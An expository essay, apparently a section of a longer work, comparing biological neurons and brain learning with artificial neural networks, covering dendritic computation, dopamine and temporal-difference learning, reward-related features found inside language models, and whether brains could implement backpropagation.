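Poirazi and Mel's network predicted average firing rates. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large a network has to be to predict individual spikes to the millisecond. They fed random excitatory and inhibitory spikes to a detailed simulation of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell and trained networks to reproduce its output. The most successful networks were convolutional, with filters that slide along time instead of across an image.

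As a check, they imitated a much simpler model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the voltage leak away, and fires at a threshold. A single hidden unit was enough. For the pyramidal cell, they used seven layers of 128 channels each. This network's score of 0.9911 means that, given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated a spike as more likely in the right one 99.1 per cent of the time. This is very good, but the neuron is silent in almost every millisecond, so a network that raised a false alarm in only 0.2 per cent of the silent ones would still add two spikes a second, as many as some cortical neurons fire.

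When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well. They had raised the input rates to keep the cell firing as often as before, so weaker input does not explain the change. Without NMDA receptors, synapses on the tuft, the dendrites furthest from the cell body, had almost no influence on the output.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the 2021 version of the study, for which the researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes. When the simulated neuron included NMDA receptors, the networks needed five to eight layers to reach a score of 0.991. The researchers' institute, ELSC, equates this to 600 to 900 artificial units per neuron in *In the Spotlight*, but adds that future work has to determine which of the neuron's abilities the brain uses.

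The number of layers describes how one type of network imitated one simulation, rather than a property of neurons. The simulation received random input instead of what a cell receives in a behaving rat. The number also depends on the chosen score. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the networks were already close to their best performance with four layers. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training did not find.

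*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller model of the simulated cell. A convolutional network has no memory, so to predict the cell's output at each millisecond, it has to process the previous 153 milliseconds of input from 1,278 channels, or almost 200,000 numbers. A real neuron carries traces of past input in its voltages and chemical concentrations. Spieler and colleagues therefore gave their model memory values that fade at different rates, and updated them at each step with a small network that had one hidden layer. The model matched the simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers instead of roughly 10 million. A version that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed only 8,000.

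The network therefore needed so many layers partly because it had no memory. But the smaller model still needed about 20 memory values, and its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the hidden layer. A weighted sum that fades over time is not enough to reproduce this simulated cell's behavior. A neuron also can't be trained like a seven-layer network, because learning mostly changes its synapses, which correspond to the first layer.

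### Human dendrites

Researchers can keep slices of human cortex alive after surgeons remove the tissue when treating epilepsy or brain tumours. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) discuss the first electrical recordings from the dendrites of neurons in these slices. In one study, Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues (2020) found an unusual calcium spike in cells of layers 2 and 3. The spike was largest when the stimulus only just reached the threshold, and it shrank as the stimulus got stronger.

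A dendrite with this property can compute exclusive-or, the rule in the monkey example, which a threshold on a weighted sum cannot compute. Suppose the dendrite's response is 0 for a total input of 0, 1 for a total of 1, and 0 again for a total of 2. If two inputs each contribute 1, the dendrite responds to either one alone but not to both. Gidon's group demonstrated this in a computer model based on their recordings, according to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025). Nobody has yet observed a neuron in a living person doing this computation. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* reports a separate model in which the dendrite's response rose and then fell as more synapses became active. Without calcium channels, the response only rose and levelled off.

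A single artificial unit could also compute exclusive-or if its activation function went up and then down. The usual functions only go up, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute it. The human dendrite may therefore let the brain use fewer cells, but a small network could compute anything the dendrite does.

Human neurons are larger than those of rodents. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres for human cells in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues describe, a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, and a rat cell 14. They caution that it is uncertain whether all human neurons have NMDA spikes.

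In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024), Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues used the imitation test to score neurons for complexity. They trained networks of a fixed size to imitate different simulated neurons, and gave a neuron a higher score if the network imitated it less accurately. Human pyramidal cells scored higher than those of rats, mainly because of their larger, differently branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors. The press release for the version published in 2026, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, stretches the comparison from rats to "other mammals" and suggests that the difference may help to explain human intelligence.

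That goes well beyond the evidence, because the index measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, not how useful its output is. A program that scrambles its input, for example, is very hard to imitate but recognises nothing. Shapira and colleagues also note that other mammals have neurons with large dendritic trees, so it would help to know how those cells score.

### Spikes and their timing

A neuron sends spikes at particular moments, whereas an artificial unit outputs a number. In 2010 Branco and colleagues activated synapses one after another along a single dendrite. The cell responded more strongly when the sequence ran towards the cell body than away from it. A unit that added up all the inputs would give the same output for both sequences. Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network with four hidden units could reproduce a simulation of such a branch, and that one of these units had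 learned to respond more strongly to the inward sequence. Artificial networks can therefore handle timing, but they need several units and access to past input.

Shapira and colleagues describe experiments in which human cells in layers 2 and 3 tracked inputs that fluctuated up to 400 to 600 times a second, while rat cells tracked only up to 100 to 200. A cell doesn't have to fire that often to do this, as long as its spikes keep falling in the same part of the cycle.

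A disadvantage of spikes is that a single neuron's firing rate takes time to read. A neuron that fires ten times a second sends only one spike, on average, in a tenth of a second. Brains can read the rate faster by combining spikes from many neurons. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* proposes that dendrites help too. Its theory calculates the best way for a dendrite to combine spikes, given how the neurons that send them usually behave. The theory correctly predicted how two types of pyramidal cell respond to patterns of input.

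### Excitation, inhibition and the other parts

Most neurons only excite or only inhibit their targets because they release the same transmitters at all their synapses, a rule called Dale's principle. Suppose a cell should respond to A unless B is also present. An artificial network can do this with a weight of 1 from A and −1 from B. If B is an excitatory neuron, it has to excite an inhibitory neuron, which then inhibits the target. This produces the same result but requires an extra cell and takes a few milliseconds longer. The delay can be useful because it gives the target a brief window to respond to A.

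Jonathan Cornford, Blake Richards and colleagues (2021) tested whether this restriction matters for learning. Networks that obeyed Dale's principle had usually learned worse than ordinary ones. Cornford's group gave the inhibitory units the same input as the excitatory units they inhibit, as often happens in the brain, and adjusted the training to suit this arrangement. These networks learned as well as ordinary ones.

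Electrical synapses also join some neurons through channels that let current flow directly between the cells, usually in both directions. If one cell is at −60 millivolts and the other at −50, the current moves both towards −55, which helps groups of neurons fire together. A weight in an artificial network works in only one direction, so the network needs two weights to imitate a two-way connection.

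Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also affect computation. Astrocytes may adjust synapses, and other glia wrap axons in myelin, an insulating layer that makes spikes travel faster and so helps determine which spikes arrive together.

Chemical synapses also differ from artificial weights, which are fixed multipliers. *Brain-like hardware, do we need it?* explains that synapses strengthen or weaken briefly after use, so a synapse passes on some input rates better than others. They are also noisy, because a spike often fails to release any transmitter. Averaging 100 independent synapses reduces this noise to a tenth, so a brain needs some redundancy where an artificial network could use a single exact weight. Noise may also be useful if it forces brains to use more orderly representations, as weight noise did in Braun and colleagues' small networks.

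### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of fewer than 30 neurons, controls its stomach muscles. Its pyloric circuit, described earlier, produces a rhythm that filters food and repeats about once a second. Other neurons produce the gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach and takes several seconds per cycle. Model pyloric circuits with different synapses can produce the same rhythm, and in the real ganglion one set of connections can produce many rhythms.

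Eve Marder and others removed the ganglion, kept it alive in a dish, and bathed it in one neuromodulator at a time. Each neuromodulator produced its own version of the pyloric rhythm, with a different speed or a different order and strength of firing. Some neurons could switch from the pyloric rhythm to the gastric one. The neuromodulators opened or closed ion channels and strengthened or weakened existing synapses, so no new connections had to grow. When experimenters blocked the nerve that supplies neuromodulators, the pyloric rhythm slowed or stopped, although the wiring within the ganglion was intact.

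A modeller can imitate part of this by letting a signal change a unit's bias. If a modulator lowered the bias of the unit in the first worked example from −0.2 to −1, the output would fall from 0.7 to 0 even though the inputs and weights stayed the same. A language model with fixed weights can also translate or add, depending on the prompt. But the prompt is ordinary input, whereas a neuromodulator can change how a whole circuit processes its input, and its effects can last for minutes.

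The ganglion also keeps its rhythm in the dish, without food or any other sensory input, because one of its neurons fires in bursts on its own. The cortex is always active too, which is one reason a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. This variation is noise to someone who only wants to predict the average response, but it may carry information about what the animal was doing or expecting.

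### Feedback

Cortical areas such as V1 receive feedback from the areas they send signals to. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, point out that pyramidal cells receive sensory input and this feedback in electrically separate compartments. Much of the feedback arrives at the tuft. In the simulated cell, synapses on the tuft had little effect without NMDA receptors. If the same is true of real cells, dendritic spikes help make feedback effective.

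Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures of objects that monkeys recognised easily but convolutional networks without feedback often got wrong. The objects in these pictures could be identified from activity in the inferior temporal cortex about 30 milliseconds later than those in easier pictures, which suggested that the brain was using extra rounds of processing. Kar and DiCarlo (2021) then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex that connects back to this area. The late activity became less informative, and the monkeys got worse at recognising objects.

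A transformer with 100 layers always passes a token through 100 layers, however hard the problem is, and its only loop back to the first layer runs through the tokens it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, much less than the thousands of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Feedback in the cortex can send a whole pattern of activity back repeatedly until the pattern settles.

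A network without feedback could still do the cortex's computations, because ten rounds of a recurrent network are equivalent to ten layers with the same weights. The advantages of feedback are that the same neurons can do all ten rounds and that the brain can stop after three if the picture is easy.

### Energy use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so the two use similar amounts of energy for a short answer.

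Training takes far more energy. David Patterson and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 7,000 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's disadvantage, because millions of people can share one trained network and the figure for the brain leaves out the evolution that shaped it.

Some of the brain's energy efficiency comes from the features above. A neuron uses much less energy when it isn't firing, and most neurons fire rarely. Synapses also store connection strengths where the brain uses them, while ordinary computer chips use a lot of energy moving weights between memory and processor. A network on a computer can often reproduce the same computation, but with more energy.

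### Deciding which details matter

Any useful model leaves things out. Beniaguev and colleagues started from a simulation that reproduced most of what experimenters had seen in the cell, but found it very hard to extract general principles from its thousands of equations. A critic of artificial networks therefore has to show that a particular missing detail matters, not just list what is missing.

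One way to test this is to remove the detail, let the rest of the system readjust, and see whether the computation changes. Without the readjustment, a detail can look essential only because the rest of the system was tuned to it, as the real wiring did in some of Liu's fly models. By this test, NMDA receptors matter for how a simulated pyramidal cell turns input into spikes, and neuromodulators matter for the crab's rhythms. Dale's principle made little difference to what Cornford's networks could learn once the researchers had adapted the design and training.

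Whether a neuron's biological details matter also depends on the computation. Cueva and colleagues' heading network developed much of the fly's compass circuit with units that had no dendrites or spikes, so neither is needed to explain how a ring of cells stores a direction. They may be needed to explain how quickly the fly does it, or with how little energy.

Even if a detail matters for one cell, a network without it may be able to compensate with more units. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) treats this as a question of how to divide a fixed number of adjustable values, P = N(kₑ + k_c), where N is the number of neurons, kₑ is the number of values inside each neuron, and k_c is the number for its connections. A million values could make 10,000 simple neurons with 100 each or 1,000 elaborate ones with 1,000 each. If the two networks can do the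 same job, the best match for a pyramidal cell may be a small group of units, and an experimenter looking for a single matching unit may not find one even when the computation is the same.

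## How each system learns: backpropagation and dopamine

A brain's synapses and a network's weights both change with experience, so each system needs a signal that determines which connections change and in which direction. Brains and machines appear to share one such signal, the reward prediction error. Researchers still dispute whether brains have anything like backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all artificial networks.

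### Reward prediction error

In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference (TD) learning, a way for a machine to predict rewards. At each step, it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation at one moment and s′ is the situation at the next. V(s) is the total future reward the learner predicts in situation s, and r is the reward it receives. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a small learning rate.

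Suppose a monkey receives a drop of juice worth 1, with γ = 1 and no further reward. If the juice is unexpected, V(s) is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. If the monkey fully expects it, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the monkey expects juice and gets none, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The error is also +1 when a light that reliably precedes the juice comes on unexpectedly, because the prediction rises from 0 to 1.

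In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared these errors with recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. The monkeys learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst after the juice. After several days of training, they responded to the light instead of the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its usual rate just when the juice was due. Nothing else happened at that moment, so the drop must have reflected a prediction.

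The theory also explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the food is fully expected and the error is zero. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue. This is evidence that dopamine neurons drive learning as the error does in the theory, as well as responding as the theory predicts.

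Sutton and Barto drew on how animals behave in learning experiments, so their method was bound to resemble animal learning in some ways. But they did not design it to fit dopamine neurons, which makes its match with the recordings more impressive.

Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their rate can rise much further than it can fall. This can mislead experimenters who average activity over trials. If a reward comes on half of the trials, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5, which average zero. If firing shows negative errors at only a fifth of their size, the average is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) calculated that this averaging would produce a gradual rise in activity before the reward, which other researchers had interpreted as a signal of uncertainty.

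### Many predictions at once

In the original theory, the brain predicts only the average future reward. In distributional reinforcement learning, an AI method, a machine learns how likely each size of reward is. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether mice do something similar.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A learner that weights positive and negative errors equally settles on a prediction of 5. If it weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones, its prediction V settles where 3(10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. With the opposite weighting, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 produces a negative error for the prediction of 7.5 and a positive error for the other two. Together, the three predictions provide information about the spread of rewards that the average alone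 does not.

*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence for distributional reinforcement learning in dopamine neurons. These neurons differ in the reward size at which their response switches from negative to positive, and in how heavily they weight positive errors relative to negative ones. The two properties are correlated, as the theory predicts. Researchers also reconstructed the distribution of rewards from the recordings. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex.

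These results are good evidence of a match because the idea came from machines and made specific predictions about neurons. But dopamine neurons may differ from one another for other reasons too. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that separate populations of these neurons carried different mixtures of information about rewards and behaviour (*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*).

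### Challenges to the dopamine theory

In most versions of TD learning, how much an animal learns from a reward does not depend on how long it waited for that reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in thirsty mice in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. A short tone preceded each drop of sugar water. Mice that waited about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials to learn to lick at the tone, while mice that waited about 600 seconds needed only 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so the extra trials gave the first group no advantage.

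The pattern held for waits from 30 to 600 seconds. With an hour between trials, the mice learned in 3.6 trials, fewer than any other group needed but more than the predicted 1.3. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned slowly, so the advantage of long waits did not come from fewer trials per day.

Burke and colleagues favour a model in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it. The animal keeps track of how often the cue came before the reward and converts this into how often the reward follows the cue:

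p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

If the tone precedes 80 per cent of rewards but is twice as common as the reward, the reward follows 40 per cent of tones. The conversion works only if all its terms cover the same stretch of past experience. The animal updates p(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each update must count ten times as much.

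This model, which was Burke and colleagues' own, fitted the data best. Even a TD model with learning rates adjusted for the waiting time did not reproduce the whole pattern, though they tested only particular versions of TD learning. The result is a serious problem for standard TD models, but there is still evidence that dopamine responds to unexpected rewards.

Other experiments have not settled the dispute. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards without a cue weakened a learned association more than extra rewards that followed another cue, and took this as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues, however, that animals may treat the two cues as similar, so that rewards after one help to preserve the association with the other.

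Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that these ramps depend on the time between trials, a pattern that temporal-difference (TD) models can reproduce only with extra assumptions. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, keep the prediction-error theory but add the assumption that learned values gradually decay. This decay can explain why dopamine ramps up in some regions but responds only to the cue in others. Such adjustments may be correct, but each one makes the general theory harder to refute.

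### Prediction errors inside language models

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The model played a text game with two left-or-right choices per round, and only the second choice brought a reward. It had to learn from earlier rounds which first choice led to the better options. It often found the best strategy, and its choices fit a TD learner better than a learner that used only immediate rewards.

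The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and compared the features with the errors a TD learner would have made. The most closely matching feature had a correlation of 0.58. When they set this feature to zero before each choice, the model played worse and less like a TD learner. Switching off the feature least correlated with TD errors did not make the model play less like a TD learner. In a second game, the model predicted the moves of a program that was learning to cross a grid. Four features with correlations of at least 0.75 mattered for these predictions.

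This is a causal result, but the signal functions differently from dopamine. Dopamine helps change synapses, whereas Llama's weights stayed fixed throughout the game. The feature affected how the model used the earlier rounds in its prompt, and anything the model learned disappeared with the prompt.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models solving mathematics problems. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly, and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the values in a layer, which they call "value neurons", were enough. Setting the top 1 per cent to zero in a single layer reduced accuracy from 75 to 20 per cent on average across four layers, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the value neurons also had little effect on factual recall in the one layer where they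 tested it.

They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks whether the latest paragraph has made a correct answer more or less likely. They estimated that likelihood by having the model finish each partial solution several times and counting the correct answers. When they used the neurons' signal to choose between four possible next steps, accuracy averaged 72 per cent across three models, compared with 66 per cent when the choice was random.

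The experiments do not establish everything that the names "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" imply. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary because some of the "value neurons" may have unusually large activations that the model needs for other reasons. They did not ablate the "dopamine neurons". A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, as Hu and colleagues warned.

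### One signal for everyone, or one for each

Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so they all get roughly the same information. Suppose 1,000 synapses change slightly at random and the animal then gets more reward than expected. Nearly half of the changes may have been harmful, but the animal's brain cannot identify them from the reward alone. An animal can learn by strengthening whatever came before success, but it needs many trials to separate the helpful changes from the rest.

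Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing a separate error for each unit. For layer l of a network, the errors are

eₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ eₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(zₗ)

Here eₗ₊₁ lists the errors in the next layer, and Wₗ₊₁ contains the weights from this layer to the next. The ᵀ means the weights apply in reverse, from the next layer back to this one. The list zₗ contains each unit's total input, f′ is the slope of the activation function at that total, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each weight then changes by the product of −η, the error of the unit it leads to, and the activation of the unit it comes from, where η is the learning rate.

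Suppose a hidden unit connects to two output units with weights of 2 and −1. The first output is too high by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. If the hidden unit is active and the slope of its activation function is 1, the hidden unit's error is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If one of its inputs has an activation of 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight from that input changes by −0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.1. Backpropagation repeats this calculation for each earlier layer, back to the first.

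### Why backpropagation seemed impossible in a brain

Francis Crick argued in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that brains were unlikely to work this way. Errors would have to travel quickly back along axons, which normally carry spikes in only one direction. Separate feedback neurons could carry the errors, but their synapses would need the same strengths as the forward ones. In the example, the feedback synapses would need strengths of exactly 2 and −1. Nobody knew how one synapse could copy the strength of another.

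Critics raised two other problems. The first is that a network computes its output in one phase and its errors in another, using activations stored from the first phase, while the brain has no obvious switch between such phases. The second is that errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. If the same neurons carried both activity and errors, other cells would also need some way to tell the two signals apart.

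### Feedback with the wrong weights

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the feedback weights do not have to match the forward weights. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adapt to them.

A network with one hidden unit shows how. Its output is w × v × x, where x is the input, v is the weight into the hidden unit and w is the weight out of it. Suppose the input and the desired output are both 1, and the weights start at v = 0 and w = −0.5. The output is 0, which is too low. Backpropagation would lower v, because w is negative. Feedback alignment with a fixed feedback weight of +1 raises v instead, so the output first falls to about −0.19. But once v is above zero, the ordinary update to w raises w, which eventually becomes positive. With small steps, training ends at about v = 1.52 and w =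 0.66, which multiply to 1. The forward weight w now has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback pushes v in the right direction.

Feedback alignment works well in small networks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it and related methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The next year, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training the feedback weights too. In one of their methods, each forward weight and its feedback counterpart receive the same update, and both also shrink slightly at every step. Because the updates are identical, only the shrinking changes the difference between the two weights. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent per step, the difference falls to less than 1 per cent of its original size after 500 steps. The method doesn't require copying one weight to the other, although a brain would still have to give both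 synapses the same update.

### Errors in activity and in dendrites

Predictive coding computes errors differently. Each layer predicts the activity of its neighbour, and error neurons fire according to the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network's activity settles to reduce these differences, and then each synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that these changes can closely approximate backpropagation. The theory requires error neurons in the right places, time for the activity to settle, and, in its basic form, matching forward and feedback weights.

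Other models put the errors inside ordinary pyramidal cells. The model by Guerguiev and colleagues relies on these cells' separate compartments for sensory input and feedback, which let a cell receive feedback without mixing it into its current response. The network responds to an image, and then a teaching signal pushes the output towards the right answer. The difference between the feedback to a cell's dendrites before and after the push determines how its synapses change. The paper's reviewers pointed out that some researchers see feedback mainly as a way to produce activity, not to teach.

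Quanta Magazine's *Neuron Bursts Can Mimic Famous AI Learning Strategy* describes a model in which bursts of spikes serve as the teaching signal. Feedback to the dendrites makes a cell more likely to fire a burst instead of a single spike. Synapses strengthen when bursts are more common than usual and weaken when they are rarer, so the cell can represent both positive and negative errors. The cell can keep sending its ordinary signal at the same time, which reduces the need for separate signaling and learning phases.

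### Teaching signals in mouse dendrites

To test any of these models, experimenters need to know which neurons should become more active and which less. They usually don't know this for a natural skill, because nobody knows how each neuron contributes to it. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (*Nature*, February 2026), Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues solved this problem by deciding the neurons' contributions themselves.

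Researchers connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a brain-computer interface, which turned the neurons' activity into a picture on a screen. One group of neurons moved the picture towards a target, and the other group moved it away. When the picture reached the target, the mouse received a sugary reward. According to MIT, the mice got occasional rewards by chance at first, and within a week they had learned to activate the first group while keeping the second quiet.

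The researchers filmed calcium activity in these neurons' cell bodies and dendrites every day. A neuron's spikes also spread back into its dendrites, so dendritic activity alone would not distinguish a teaching signal from the cell's own firing. They therefore studied how dendritic activity related to cell-body activity, and how this relationship changed when the mouse succeeded or failed. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals, as expected if the dendrites carry errors specific to each neuron's role. When the researchers suppressed the dendritic signals, the mice did not learn the task.

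This result is strong evidence against the view that all neurons receive the same teaching signal. Dopamine alone could not easily produce opposite signals in neighbouring cells. But feedback alignment, predictive coding and several other methods also require signals specific to each neuron, so the result does not favour backpropagation over them.

To show that the brain uses backpropagation, researchers would need evidence that errors travel back through several layers and that each neuron's error depends on its forward connections. This task provides no such evidence, because a computer linked the neurons to the picture, and no feedback pathway in the mouse could have matched that link beforehand. The brain had to learn from experience which neurons helped, perhaps by detecting which changes in activity moved the picture the right way. This is less direct than backpropagation, which calculates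 each neuron's error from the known weights.

The result of the suppression experiment also has more than one explanation. If feedback to the dendrites helps a mouse control its neurons as well as learn to control them, suppressing it could prevent success without removing a teaching signal. The opposite signals could partly reflect the mouse's attempts to activate one group of neurons and quieten the other. A teaching role is more likely because the signals were related to success and failure, but testing this directly would require imposing an artificial signal and checking whether the synapses changed as predicted.

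### How much each system needs to learn from

Even if the brain used backpropagation, it would learn language from far fewer words than a language model does. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the BabyLM challenge in 2023, estimate that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

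Some of this gap exists because companies want models that know about law, chemistry and programming as well as grammar. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words. On the challenge's tests of grammar and understanding, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, though their training repeated the same text many times. Word counts also leave out what children learn by seeing and touching the things people talk about, and by asking questions.

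Evolution gives children a further advantage, but the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes. Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the genome must specify compact wiring rules, which give animals many abilities at birth and make others easy to learn. Evolution may have given children brain circuits and learning rules that let them learn more from each example, but it did not give them English vocabulary, since a child can learn any language.

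Burke and colleagues showed that such rules can depend on timing. Their mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times as far apart. In the usual training of a network, a pause between two examples makes no difference. Researchers who count only examples will therefore miss part of what determines how fast animals learn.

### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout life, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Further training can damage what a model has already learned. Gershman and colleagues' network, for example, forgot how to classify digits when it learned to classify clothes.

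One remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new events quickly and replaying them to the cortex, which learns slowly and combines them with older knowledge.

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) took another idea from brains, in which some synapses become harder to change after learning. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

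L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. Important weights therefore stay close to their old values, while the others can change freely. This reduces forgetting, but as the network protects more weights, fewer are left for learning new tasks. Brains also forget, so they differ from networks only in degree, but no standard language model acquires skills over decades as a person does.

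### When the learning rule matters

Different learning rules can produce similar representations if the task and the data allow few good solutions. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding produced striped filters without labels, and classifiers learn similar filters from labels by backpropagation. Cueva and colleagues' heading network also developed similar representations when trained with a second algorithm. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence that two systems share a learning rule.

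The learning rule matters more when a task has many solutions. Suppose a unit with two inputs must output 2 when both are 1. Any two weights that add up to 2 will work. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and ends at 1 and 1. A rule that changes only the first weight ends at 2 and 0. The two units give the same output on every training example, but if only the first input is active, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 2. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't appear on the training examples.

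Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues (2024) describe a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the fish but can't hear the water. With backpropagation, the missing sound weakens the connections from the sight of the river, and the bear expects less smell next time. In a network whose activity settles before its weights change, as in predictive coding, other connections adjust to preserve the expected smell. Song and colleagues report that networks of this kind reproduce several results from experiments with people and rats. These results reveal more about the learning rule than the final representations do, because they show how one error affects other knowledge.

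Recordings made during learning could also help identify the brain's learning rule. Aran Nayebi and colleagues (2020) trained simulated networks with different rules and found that a simple classifier could often identify the rule from changes in the units' activity, even with noisy data from only some of the units. Real brains may use rules that nobody has simulated, in which case a classifier could only pick the closest match among the rules it was trained on.

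Harnett's method allows a more direct test. After a mouse has learned the task, experimenters could swap the roles of a few neurons without changing what the mouse sees when it succeeds. If the dendritic signals are errors, they should reverse in those neurons and stay the same in the others, before the neurons' firing changes. To test for backpropagation in particular, experimenters would then have to record from the neurons that send input to these cells, and check whether the errors in those input neurons depend on the strengths of their synapses onto these cells.
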